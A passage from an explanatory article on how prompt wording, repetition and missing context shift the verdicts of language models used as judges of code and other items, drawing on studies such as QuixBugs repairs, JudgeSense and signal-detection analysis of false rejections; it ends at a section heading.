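# How prompt wording and missing context change a language model's judgements

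## The judgement and the replies a model can give

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can serve as a judge. A person or another program gives it an item, such as a piece of code, a factual statement or another model's answer, and asks for a verdict. Programmers use such judges to review code, and researchers use them to grade answers that no automatic test can mark. Weng, Feng and Xie observe in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) that they have become the usual evaluator in safety tests of AI agents. People use the verdicts to block a change to a program, rank one model above another, or declare an agent safe. The verdict for the same item can change with the wording of the question and with whether the model is told what the item is for.

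### An early case

Weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sobania, Hanna and colleagues tested how well it could repair code in *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (2023). They used the 40 Python programs of *QuixBugs*, which are classic algorithms, each with a defect on one line. The programs come from a contest in which people had one minute to supply a fix. The researchers removed all comments, because some contained the solution, and put the same question above every program: "Does this program have a bug? How to fix it?"

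The researchers gave ChatGPT each of the 40 programs four times, in independent requests. It repaired 19 of them at least once, but it was inconsistent. The counts for each program add up to only 32 correct repairs in 160 requests, and it repaired just two programs every time. The researchers sorted the replies by hand into six classes. The most common was a request for more information about the program or the bug, followed by a statement that the code seemed to have no bug. The other classes were a correct fix, a fix for something that was not the bug, a correct fix that introduced a new bug, and a working rewrite that didn't identify the bug.

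The researchers started again on the 21 programs still unsolved and answered a wrong reply with one hint. They told the model that the function did not work and gave an example input, with either the correct output or the error message it produced. The number of solved programs rose by 12, to 31. The model solved three of the 12 in its first reply of the new run, before any hint, so the hints account for nine.

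In one longer exchange, ChatGPT asked what a program was meant to do, was told, and still missed the bug. The program, `bitcount`, should count the 1s in the binary form of a number, but a wrong operator makes it loop forever. ChatGPT first replied that it could not tell whether there was a bug without knowing the expected behaviour and the input that caused trouble. When the researchers supplied the expected behaviour, it replied that the function appeared to do exactly that and suggested some test values. It acknowledged the fault only after they pointed out the endless loop for the input 1, and two of the four replacements it then offered still had the problem.

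These results are dated. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT-O1 Kill All Bugs?*, repeated the test with later OpenAI models, which have also long since been replaced. GPT-4o repaired 35 of the 40 programs at the first attempt and 38 after seeing the failed tests; o1-preview repaired 38 and then all 40. The scoring was probably more generous, because Hu and colleagues checked repairs with tests, while Sobania and colleagues rejected a working rewrite that did not address the original bug. Even so, the improvement suggests that many of the requests for information in 2023 came from weak reading of the code. For example, a capable reader can tell without asking that a function called `gcd` that takes two numbers is almost certainly meant to find their greatest common divisor.

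### What goes into a judgement

Sobania and colleagues varied only the program, which is the item. The prompt template is the fixed wording around the item, which a tester reuses for every item. The context is everything the judge receives besides the item and the question, such as the program's purpose, the code that calls it, the data a model was trained on, or the name of an author. In the 2023 study, the first request supplied almost no context apart from the names left in the code. The study also set no limit on the permitted answers. ChatGPT could reply with any text, which is why some of its replies were requests for information.

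Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used a fuller prompt. Their longest template assigns the model the role of a senior software engineer and has two slots, one for a requirement in plain English and one for the code. It first asks whether the code satisfies the requirement and allows only YES or NO as the answer. It then asks for an explanation and a repair if the answer was NO. The requirement is context that states the intent, meaning what the program should achieve or what the person asking wants to achieve.

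*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) argues against overlooking the prompt template, which is easy to do because the template stays the same from item to item. If two templates with the same meaning draw different verdicts from one model, the judge is the model together with its prompt, and a result for one combination of model and prompt may not hold for another.

### Five replies to one function

The programs in *QuixBugs* have a right answer that a good enough reader can find. The following function does not:

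```python
def price_to_pay(price, age):
    if age > 65:
        return price * 0.8
    return price
```

If customers aged exactly 65 should get the discount, the function is wrong and the comparison should be `>=`, but if the discount starts at 66, the function is correct. The code doesn't show which rule is intended, so a more capable model couldn't tell either. The request is underspecified, meaning that more than one answer is correct without the information it leaves out. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a request as underspecified when it does not determine the user's goal.

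A judge that receives this function and the question "Does this function have a bug?" can reply in five ways.

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Reported problem | "Yes. Customers who are exactly 65 do not get the discount. Change `>` to `>=`." |
| No problem found | "No. The function correctly gives customers over 65 a 20% discount." |
| Declining to judge | "I cannot say whether this function is correct." |
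| Clarifying question | "Should a customer who is exactly 65 get the discount?" |
| Conditional verdict | "If 65-year-olds should qualify, this is a bug. If the discount starts at 66, the code is fine." |

Whether the judge reports a problem or finds none, it is assuming something about the shop's policy, and the person reading the verdict may never learn that. Declining to judge avoids this mistake but doesn't show what information would help. A clarifying question identifies the missing fact, but it requires another exchange and is of little use in an automatic pipeline with nobody to answer. A conditional verdict identifies the same fact and covers both possibilities in one reply. This works well with one unknown, but with five it becomes a long list of cases, and Herlihy and colleagues count the length of a reply as a burden on the reader.

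In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants an assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions "as appropriate". Chatbots ask less often than that guidance might suggest. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that clarifying questions were rare in all ten models they tested.

Many experiments don't let the model give most of these replies. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested whether a model took a program to be buggy by having it output a single letter, Y for at least one bug and N for none. The model counted as confident if either letter had a probability above 0.9. This is a convenient measurement for programs with known test results. With the discount function, though, the model would have to choose between the first two rows of the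 table. An even split between Y and N could then mean that the model had trouble following the code, or that it followed the code but lacked the policy.

Studies that allow free-text replies classify them differently, so their figures should be compared with care. Herlihy and colleagues use "hedging" for replies that give several answers depending on uncertain factors, which is close to a conditional verdict. *It Depends* (2025) also applies the label to merely speculative language such as "might be". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that a model should not simply answer, counts a clarifying question as abstaining, and can also count an answer that covers each possible reading. A high abstention rate there may therefore include many informative replies. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assess separately whether an AI research agent recognised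 that a request was incomplete and what it did next. The distinction is useful because an agent can notice a gap and carry on regardless.

A real reply can also belong to more than one class, which is why Su and Cardie let their classes overlap. In 2023, ChatGPT first responded to the faulty `gcd` program by saying that the algorithm appeared to be correct and that it was difficult to suggest a fix without more information about the bug. Sobania and colleagues describe this as asking for more information, but the reply also contains a judgement, which is wrong.

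### Three ways to change a prompt

Suppose a tester changes the prompt for the discount function and the verdict changes too. Whether that is a defect in the judge depends on what the tester changed.

If the tester rewords the question without changing its meaning, for instance by replacing "Does this function have a bug?" with "Is there a bug in this function?", the verdict should stay the same, apart from the variation that appears when one sends the identical prompt twice. Keeping the meaning the same is harder than it looks. The two templates in *The Coin Flip Judge?* both call for a fair evaluation, but one adds step-by-step instructions and so arguably calls for a different procedure. Weng and colleagues were stricter with the safety policies they rewrote. Three annotators compared each rewrite with its original on six points, including how strongly the policy forbids something, which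 exceptions it allows and what it prescribes by default. Under this scheme, "must not" can become "is prohibited from" but not "should avoid", which weakens the rule.

A weaker rule applies to changes that alter what the prompt asks for or suggests. A judge that reports more problems when told "List every problem, however small" than when asked "Does this function have a bug?" is following instructions. Other wordings keep the task the same but hint at the answer. For example, Slashdot's *What Happens When ChatGPT Can Find Bugs in Computer Code?*, quoting PC Magazine, reported that the researchers in the 2023 study had essentially asked "What's wrong with this code?" That wording presupposes a fault, whereas the real prompt at least began by asking whether there was a bug. *FramingQA* (2026) studies such assumptions in the question itself, as distinct from pressure that a user applies after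 the model has answered. Emphasis can also suggest an answer. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) used four prompts to have models judge how two sentences relate. One prompt was neutral, and the others directed attention to support, to contradiction or to missing information. The sentences and the permitted labels stayed the same.

The remaining kind of change adds or removes facts. The discount function is faulty if customers qualify from their 65th birthday and sound if they qualify from their 66th, so a good judge's verdict should depend on which rule is in the prompt. An irrelevant fact, such as the date of the review, should not change the verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes tests of both kinds of fact, in which judges received a user's request alone, with an explanation of the request, or with irrelevant information.

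The effects of the three can differ greatly in size, so it is worth keeping them apart rather than combining them into a single figure for "sensitivity to the prompt". *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports an experiment in which models stated which of two countries they preferred. Paraphrasing the instructions shifted the answers far less than changing the setting, for example from a news article to a Reddit post.

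The hints in the 2023 study also combined a claim that the code was faulty with a fact about what it was meant to do. A hint might be a message such as "The function does not work", followed by an input and the correct output. We therefore cannot tell from the nine extra repairs which of the two helped. Sobania and colleagues tried some variations in the wording of the original question beforehand and noted no significant effect on the results, but the paper does not list the variations.

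The same distinctions apply when testing the model itself. Elicitation is the choice of prompts, context and procedure used to find out what a model can do or thinks. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without careful elicitation, evaluators may seriously underestimate a model, including what a malicious user could get out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is only a claim about a testing configuration. In Su and Cardie's experiment, for example, models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked whether it was, but the same models nearly always answered the question when simply asked it. A tester who had seen only those answers could easily have concluded that the models had not noticed the ambiguity.

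## Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning

If a tester replaces "Does this function have a bug?" with "Is there a bug in this function?" and the verdict changes, the new wording may not be the cause. Models that run on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable output. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and pick a winner or declare a tie for each. When Yorke repeated the same setup at temperature zero, 21.2% of the outcomes changed on average.

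In another setup, the instructions also described the task as coding assistance, and 23.3% of the outcomes differed from the original ones. But outcomes also changed when the same setup was rerun, on 21.2% of the prompts for the original setup and 17.7% for the one with the description. Subtracting the average of these two figures leaves only 3.8 points that can be attributed to the description.

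### Measuring what a new wording costs

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, use the same kind of subtraction for prompts that are meant to be equivalent. They put each item to a judge four times, twice under template A and twice under template B. Comparing A with B gives the agreement across wordings, and comparing each template with its own repeat gives the agreement on repetition. They call the rate of agreement the Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS). For one judge on one task with *n* pairs of prompts, it is

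$$JSS=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{n}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the judge's two verdicts on pair $i$ match and 0 if they differ. In other words, the score is the share of pairs with matching verdicts, so a high score means low sensitivity. The cost of rewording is the difference between the score across wordings and the score on repetition:

$$\Delta JSS = JSS_{para}-JSS_{rep}$$

Suppose a judge's verdicts match its original ones on 96 of 100 items when the tester repeats the prompt, and on 90 when the tester rewords it. Rewording then lowers agreement by 6 points more than repetition alone. A tester who skipped the repeats would see 10 changed verdicts and might attribute all of them to the wording.

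The score doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are right. A judge that calls every program faulty would score a perfect 1.0, and so would one that gets every item wrong in the same way under both templates.

Agreement between two prompts is hard to interpret without also running the same prompt more than once. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.5 judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations, or 92%, after a change to its prompt. The change lowered agreement by 8 points if rerunning the original prompt would have reproduced every verdict, but had no effect on agreement if rerunning it would also have reproduced only 92%. The new prompt also added an instruction to reason before giving a verdict, so the change was more than a rewording.

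Each prompt template needs its own repeat runs, because some prompts produce much steadier verdicts than others. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, without reasoning, and dropped several other instructions, 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 21.2% for the original prompt. Between the two prompts, 41.6% of outcomes differed. The estimated effect of changing the prompt is 20.5 points after subtracting the original prompt's rate of change on a rerun, 36.0 after subtracting the verdict-only prompt's rate, and 28.2 after subtracting the average of the two.

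### Why an erratic judge can look stable

Subtracting the repeats stops testers from mistaking randomness for an effect of wording, but it can also make them underestimate a real effect. Take one item with a yes-or-no verdict, and let *p* be the probability of "yes" under template A and *q* the probability under template B. Two runs of A agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and the same formula with *q* applies to two runs of B. A run of A agrees with a run of B with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from this leaves

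$$-(p-q)^2$$

Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula for any number of possible answers. Because the formula squares the difference, moderate shifts have little effect on agreement. A rewording that moves a judge from always "yes" to always "no" on an item lowers agreement by a full point, but one that moves it from 80% "yes" to 60% lowers agreement by only 0.04.

For example, suppose a judge always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated, but a new wording reverses its verdict on 10 of 100 items. Agreement is 100% on repetition and 90% across wordings, a drop of 10 points. Now suppose the judge also gives the opposite of its usual verdict one time in five, at random. Agreement falls to 68% on repetition and 64.4% across wordings. Rewording now seems to lower agreement by only 3.6 points, even though it still reverses the usual verdict on the same 10 items.

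Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the coherence of summaries. When they called the model directly, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time when they repeated the same prompt and 79.2% when they reworded it, a difference of 20.6 points. They then ran the same test through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's work. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Agreement dropped to 68.4% on repetition and 56.0% across wordings. The apparent effect of rewording therefore shrank to 12.4 points, even though the ratings had become less consistent on both measures.

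For this reason, the researchers don't interpret results where agreement on repetition is below 90%. This rule excluded 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. It also increased their largest effect, the average loss on coherence ratings, from 15.8 points to 18.1.

### Twenty-five judges and 880 items

The items in JudgeSense come from existing datasets with human labels. The judge marks 250 statements as accurate or inaccurate and rates 250 summaries for coherence from 1 to 5. It also picks the more relevant of two passages for 250 items about COVID-19 research, and the better of two chatbot replies for another 130. Each task has five templates, and each item uses two of them. One pair for the factual statements reads:

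- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The researchers tested 25 judges from eight developers, which they reached through six providers. Most were small or mid-sized, and none came from OpenAI. All but one ran at temperature zero. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Judges included | Average loss of agreement | 95% interval |
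|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rated 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points | 11.4 to 24.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 24 | 5.7 points | 2.9 to 8.5 |
| Better reply | 20 | 4.5 points | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| More relevant passage | 24 | 3.4 points | 1.0 to 5.8 |

The intervals are based on the paper's standard errors, which account for similarities between models from the same developer. Seven of the 25 judges, for example, come from Alibaba. If they share a weakness because they share training data and methods, counting them as seven independent findings would overstate the evidence.

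This correction changes the conclusion for two of the four tasks. The researchers consider a loss of less than 2 points too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. If they count every judge as independent, the average loss exceeds the threshold on all four tasks. If they group the judges by developer, they can show this only for coherence and factual accuracy. There is still statistical evidence of some loss on the other two tasks, but that is a weak claim because the formula above implies that any two prompts that produce even slightly different probabilities will show a loss in a large enough sample.

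The researchers also dropped an earlier conclusion that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They had based it on three Anthropic models that happened to behave alike. With 25 judges, the differences between judges are about as large as those between tasks. On coherence, for example, Llama 3.1 8B lost 33.2 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2. Larger models aren't reliably more stable. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter model was the most stable on relevance.

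#### Why ratings change more than yes-or-no answers

A five-point scale has more boundaries for a judge to cross. A summary on the border between 3 and 4 may get a different rating under a new wording even if the judge's assessment has barely changed, and most of the disagreements were by a single point. To test how much the scale contributes, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low". The loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, which is still the largest of the four but about 1.3 times the loss on factual accuracy, down from three times.

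The judges also did worst on coherence. The best judge matched the human rating on 45.2% of summaries, while answering "4" every time would have matched 34.8%. Each human rating is a rounded average of three people's scores, so many summaries probably have no clearly correct rating.

A yes-or-no verdict can hide a shift in the judge's probabilities that a rating would reveal. If a new wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 70%, the verdict at temperature zero will usually still be "yes", and the test will record no change.

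#### Do the templates mean the same?

The results depend on both templates in a pair having the same meaning. An automatic check confirmed that they use the same labels in the same direction and mention the same quality, but nobody rated the forty pairs for equivalence. Some judges might treat "factually correct" as a stricter standard than "accurate", in which case some of the measured loss would come from a difference in meaning. Weng and colleagues have stronger grounds for calling their rewrites equivalent, because annotators compared each one with its original.

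An error of this kind contributed to the withdrawal of the first version of JudgeSense, from April 2026. One of its factuality templates asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate, whereas "yes" meant this in the other templates. JudgeSense therefore counted correct answers to the two kinds of template as contradictory. The apparent rate of changed verdicts was nearly the same for every judge, which suggested that the template was at fault. That version had two other serious defects. Its 75 items were written into the program's source code, although the paper described them as coming from published benchmarks. It also always put the correct candidate first in comparisons, so a judge that always answered "A" would have looked both accurate and perfectly stable.

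### A small test and a stricter one

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, published in June 2026, reports that switching between two equivalent prompts changed a quarter of majority verdicts. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of ten questions, 20 times with each prompt. The answer that won the majority of trials changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, with two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

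Randomness probably explains only a small part of this. Elsewhere in the study, the majority of 20 trials matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so chance alone would produce perhaps one change in 20. But the sample is tiny, and 5 changes in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49% even if the cases were independent. They aren't, because both judges were given the same ten questions. The result may also not generalize, since the answers were deliberately close in quality and both judges are older models from one company.

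The change also went beyond wording. The second prompt added a step-by-step instruction and left out the criteria named in the first, which were overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness. The test shows that two reasonable prompts can produce different winners, but not how often a true paraphrase would change the winner.

Rewording most affected the questions on which the judges had already wavered under the first prompt. Yorke found a similar pattern when rerunning comparisons with the same prompt. The outcome changed for 43.4% of those that had ended in a tie, against about 5% of those with a clear winner. A small change in wording, or chance alone, can change the answer to a close question. Leaving out what a program is for can also turn a simple question into a close one.

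Weng and colleagues provide better evidence about rewording, although they studied safety policies rather than questions about code. Each judge model read a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the actions complied with a policy. The researchers ran the original prompt three times to measure randomness, then tested rewritten versions of the policy. With four small judge models, equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed between identical prompts. For three of the four, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front.

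The same judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, almost always in the expected direction. These figures are hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. Still, a rewrite that changes nine verdicts in a hundred could easily affect which of two similar agents appears safer.

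They also tested a frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, on 200 items, and equivalent rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than repetition did. Clear cases under equivalent rewrites accounted for 31% of the verdict changes across their tests of this model. These changes may reflect randomness rather than wording, since rewriting did not raise the overall rate.

One such result isn't enough to show that stronger models are immune. In JudgeSense, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3.0 points on factual accuracy and 18.0 on coherence, where the average loss across all judges was similar. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 1.2 to 1.9 points on the three tasks with two possible answers.

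### Is the scoring to blame?

The first large studies of prompt sensitivity examined models answering test questions, not models acting as judges. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that formatting alone could change accuracy by up to 76 points on some benchmarks, and Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest.

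*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the option labels and takes the most probable label as the model's answer. If the model would have started its reply with "The answer is", those probabilities may be a poor guide to the option it would have chosen. Scoring programs for written answers often look for particular words or a particular format, and can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. A new template may therefore change the score without changing the substance of the model's reply.

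To test this, they gave seven models six benchmarks, each under 12 templates. They scored the replies both with rigid methods and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

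The improvement comes from accepting a correct answer in any form, which doesn't always require a language model. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions produced rankings as consistent as the judge's.

Some sensitivity remained, however. People checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues emphasise the other 73% as evidence that templates have little effect. But average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. These changes matter to someone asking about one particular program, who relies on the individual answer.

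Using a judge to score the replies also introduces the judge's own sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results, but they didn't reword the judge's prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work as a reply on this point, arguing that if a judge removes sensitivity from a benchmark, researchers still need to measure how much the judge itself adds.

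The two sets of findings are compatible. In the 2025 study, the judge had the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it. The judges in JudgeSense had to reach a verdict without the correct answer, like a model asked to find a bug in a new program.

Answer matching can distort a test of judges too. JudgeSense counts a reply that its program can't read as a disagreement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the relevance task, 32.7% of replies were unreadable under one wording and 12.2% under the other. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore had little to do with relevance, and the researchers excluded this result from their main analysis. Unreadable replies don't explain the large loss on coherence, where they made up under 1% of each judge's replies.

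### Tests on code

*Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on eight programming tasks, with 100 similar prompt templates for each task. When the task was to decide whether a Java function had a defect, some tiny changes had large effects. Renaming the options from "A." and "B." to "Alpha." and "Beta." raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 47% to 58%, but lowered CodeGemma 7B's from 49% to 42%.

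The ranking of the models also varied far more between templates on defect detection than on the other seven tasks. Kendall's W measures the consistency of the rankings. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order with every template and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.30 for defect detection and between 0.83 and 0.94 for the other tasks.

The accuracies are close to the 50% that guessing would give on a two-way choice, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem that bug-finding is unusually sensitive to wording. The test used only 100 functions, so if a model guessed afresh under every template, its score would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and its best score among 100 templates would be roughly 12 points above its average. Models that are all guessing would also have no consistent ranking. The results may therefore mainly show that these models couldn't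 do the task. The study also ran each prompt only once for this task, at a temperature slightly above zero, and limited replies to 30 tokens (about two dozen words), which left little room for reasoning.

Rankings on defect detection were also unstable in a smaller trial with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pan and colleagues chose the trial's templates partly for their large effects on the first ten models, so the trial can't show how much a typical rewording matters.

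In Yorke's more recent experiment, from 2026, 253 of the 500 prompts were about coding and the rest were about mathematics. Describing the task as coding assistance had a small effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, where the description was false. The experiment added a description instead of paraphrasing the prompt, and the judge chose between answers instead of looking for bugs. Still, the result suggests that an accurate addition to the prompt need not change verdicts on code much.

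Much of the published research on models and software security gives no way to check for such effects. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, including work on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities. They judged that 23 fully, partly or probably relied on one fixed prompt for all models and experiments or on a prompt that was inadequate for the task. Only five of those papers discussed the problem. The review didn't test how much other prompts would have changed the findings.

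## Wording that makes a model readier to report a problem

Suppose the shop's discount starts at 66, so the discount function is correct, and the prompt states this rule. A programmer could ask a model about the function in three ways:

- "Is anything wrong with this function?"
- "What is wrong with this function?"
- "Confirm that this function is correct."

The accurate answer to all three questions is that nothing is wrong with the function. The first question leaves both answers open. The second presupposes (takes for granted without stating) that the function has a fault, so a model can answer correctly only by rejecting the question. The third favours the answer that nothing is wrong, because it names the result the programmer hopes for.

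An early example of wording that presupposes a bug comes from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests how to continue the code in an editor. In September 2022, Tamkin (2022) wrote on Twitter that if you type the comment "The above function has a bug:" under a function, Copilot will suggest what the bug might be. When someone asked what happened if the function had no bug, Tamkin replied that Copilot then produced "various wrong / unhelpful things". This is to be expected from a program that continues text, because the most likely continuation of that comment describes a bug, whether or not the function has one.

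To find out whether the comment helps Copilot find bugs, a tester needs both faulty and sound functions, and a way to combine the two sets of results. A tester who tried the comment only on faulty functions could easily conclude that it helps even if it doesn't.

### Separating readiness from ability

Signal detection theory provides such a method. It starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of faulty programs in which the judge reports a problem, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of sound programs in which it does.

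The theory assumes that every program gives the judge some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the judge reports a problem when the evidence passes a threshold. Faulty programs give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. If the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, two formulas recover what the judge is doing:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

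$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means that the judge reports problems on fairly weak evidence.

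For example, a judge that reports a problem in 84% of faulty programs and 16% of sound ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. Suppose a new wording raises these rates to 98% and 50%. *d′* is still about 2, but *c* has fallen to about −1, so the judge has become readier to report problems without becoming better at recognising them, even though it now catches 14 more of every hundred faulty programs.

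The formulas break down if the judge catches every faulty program, because *z* of 100% is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this with the log-linear correction, which adds a half to the number of reports and one to the number of programs:

$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{\text{faulty programs} + 1}$$

They correct the false-alarm rate in the same way.

Overall accuracy can't replace these two measures. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that had to decide whether a request called for a tool. When requests that needed the tool and requests that didn't were weighted equally, Gemma 2 9B had an accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it for most requests, including many that didn't need it. The same analysis works for refusals, with harmful requests in place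 of faulty programs.

### Asking for an explanation and a repair

Jin and Chen tested language models as judges on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. They used three prompts to ask whether the same code met the same requirement. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for a verdict, an explanation and a repair.

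On the 164 tasks of the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to explain and repair. It accepted 2.44% of the buggy programs with the verdict-only prompt and none with either longer prompt.

With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 160 of the 164 buggy programs and 43 of the 164 correct ones. After the correction, *H* is 160.5/165, or 0.973, and *FA* is 43.5/165, or 0.264. Their *z* values are 1.92 and −0.63, so

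$$d' = 1.92 + 0.63 = 2.55$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1.92 - 0.63) = -0.65$$

With the longest prompt, the model rejected all 164 buggy programs and 120 correct ones. The corrected rejection rates are 0.997 for buggy programs and 0.730 for correct ones, with *z* values of 2.74 and 0.61. These give a *d′* of 2.13 and a *c* of −1.68.

The criterion clearly fell, but *d′* may not have. GPT-4o missed none of the 164 buggy programs, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2%. At a rate of one in 1,300, *d′* would still be 2.55, but at 2% it would be only about 1.5. The criterion would be −1.3 or lower in either case.

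The extra readiness also produced many false alarms. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 additional false alarms for each additional bug caught.

The request for an explanation must itself have led GPT-4o to reject more programs, because both longer prompts ask for the verdict first, and the explanation comes too late to influence it. The longest prompt asks for an explanation and a repair only if the verdict is "NO", which may suggest that the programmer expects to need them. This can explain only part of GPT-4o's shift, because most of it came with the middle prompt, which asks for an explanation of either verdict.

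#### The other four models

Applying the same calculation to the error rates of all five models on HumanEval gives the following values, in the order verdict only, verdict with explanation, and verdict with explanation and repair:

| Model | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.55, 2.53, 2.13 | −0.65, −1.48, −1.68 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.55, 2.57, 2.72 | −0.65, −0.88, −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.00, 2.16, 1.98 | −0.35, −0.35, −0.58 |
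| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.83, 1.53, 1.66 | −0.56, −0.28, −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76, 0.38, 0.53 | −0.56, −1.29, −1.26 |

Claude started from the same error rates as GPT-4o but changed much less. With the longest prompt, it rejected 36.0% of the correct programs, up from 26.2%, and accepted one buggy program instead of four. Mistral became more lenient when it had to explain its verdict, rejecting fewer correct programs and accepting more than twice as many buggy ones. When the prompt also asked for a repair, Mistral became stricter than it had been at the start.

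The smaller shifts may be partly noise. Jin and Chen report a second set of error rates for the longest prompt, as a baseline for testing a filter against false rejections. In this set, Claude rejects 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36.0%, and Gemini rejects 25.0% instead of 34.1%. Claude's two results for the same prompt differ by ten points, which is as large as its whole shift, and Gemini's shift disappears with the second figure. GPT-4o's shift remains with its second figure, 70.7%.

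#### Reasons for rejecting correct code

The two longer prompts produced 4,190 false rejections with an explanation. Jin and Chen sorted them by the main reason given:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a rule that the requirement does not contain | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, for example `<` instead of `<=` | 13.2% |
| The model misread the requirement | 11.7% |

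Complaints about speed or style were rare. Complaints in the largest group often lacked an example input showing the alleged error, so a programmer would have had little to check.

Some of these rejections may have been reasonable. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a requirement can allow several behaviours while the reference program implements only one, so a model may be penalised for preferring another. This could explain why the false-alarm rates are so high with every prompt, but not why some prompts raise them, since the programs and requirements were the same for each prompt.

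A correct rejection didn't always mean that the model had found the bug. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o's explanations named the right type of bug for only 59.1% of the buggy HumanEval programs it rejected. They described the symptom correctly for 98.2%, but that is easy to do when the symptom is usually just "incorrect output". GPT-4o also graded these explanations itself.

### Changing what surrounds the code

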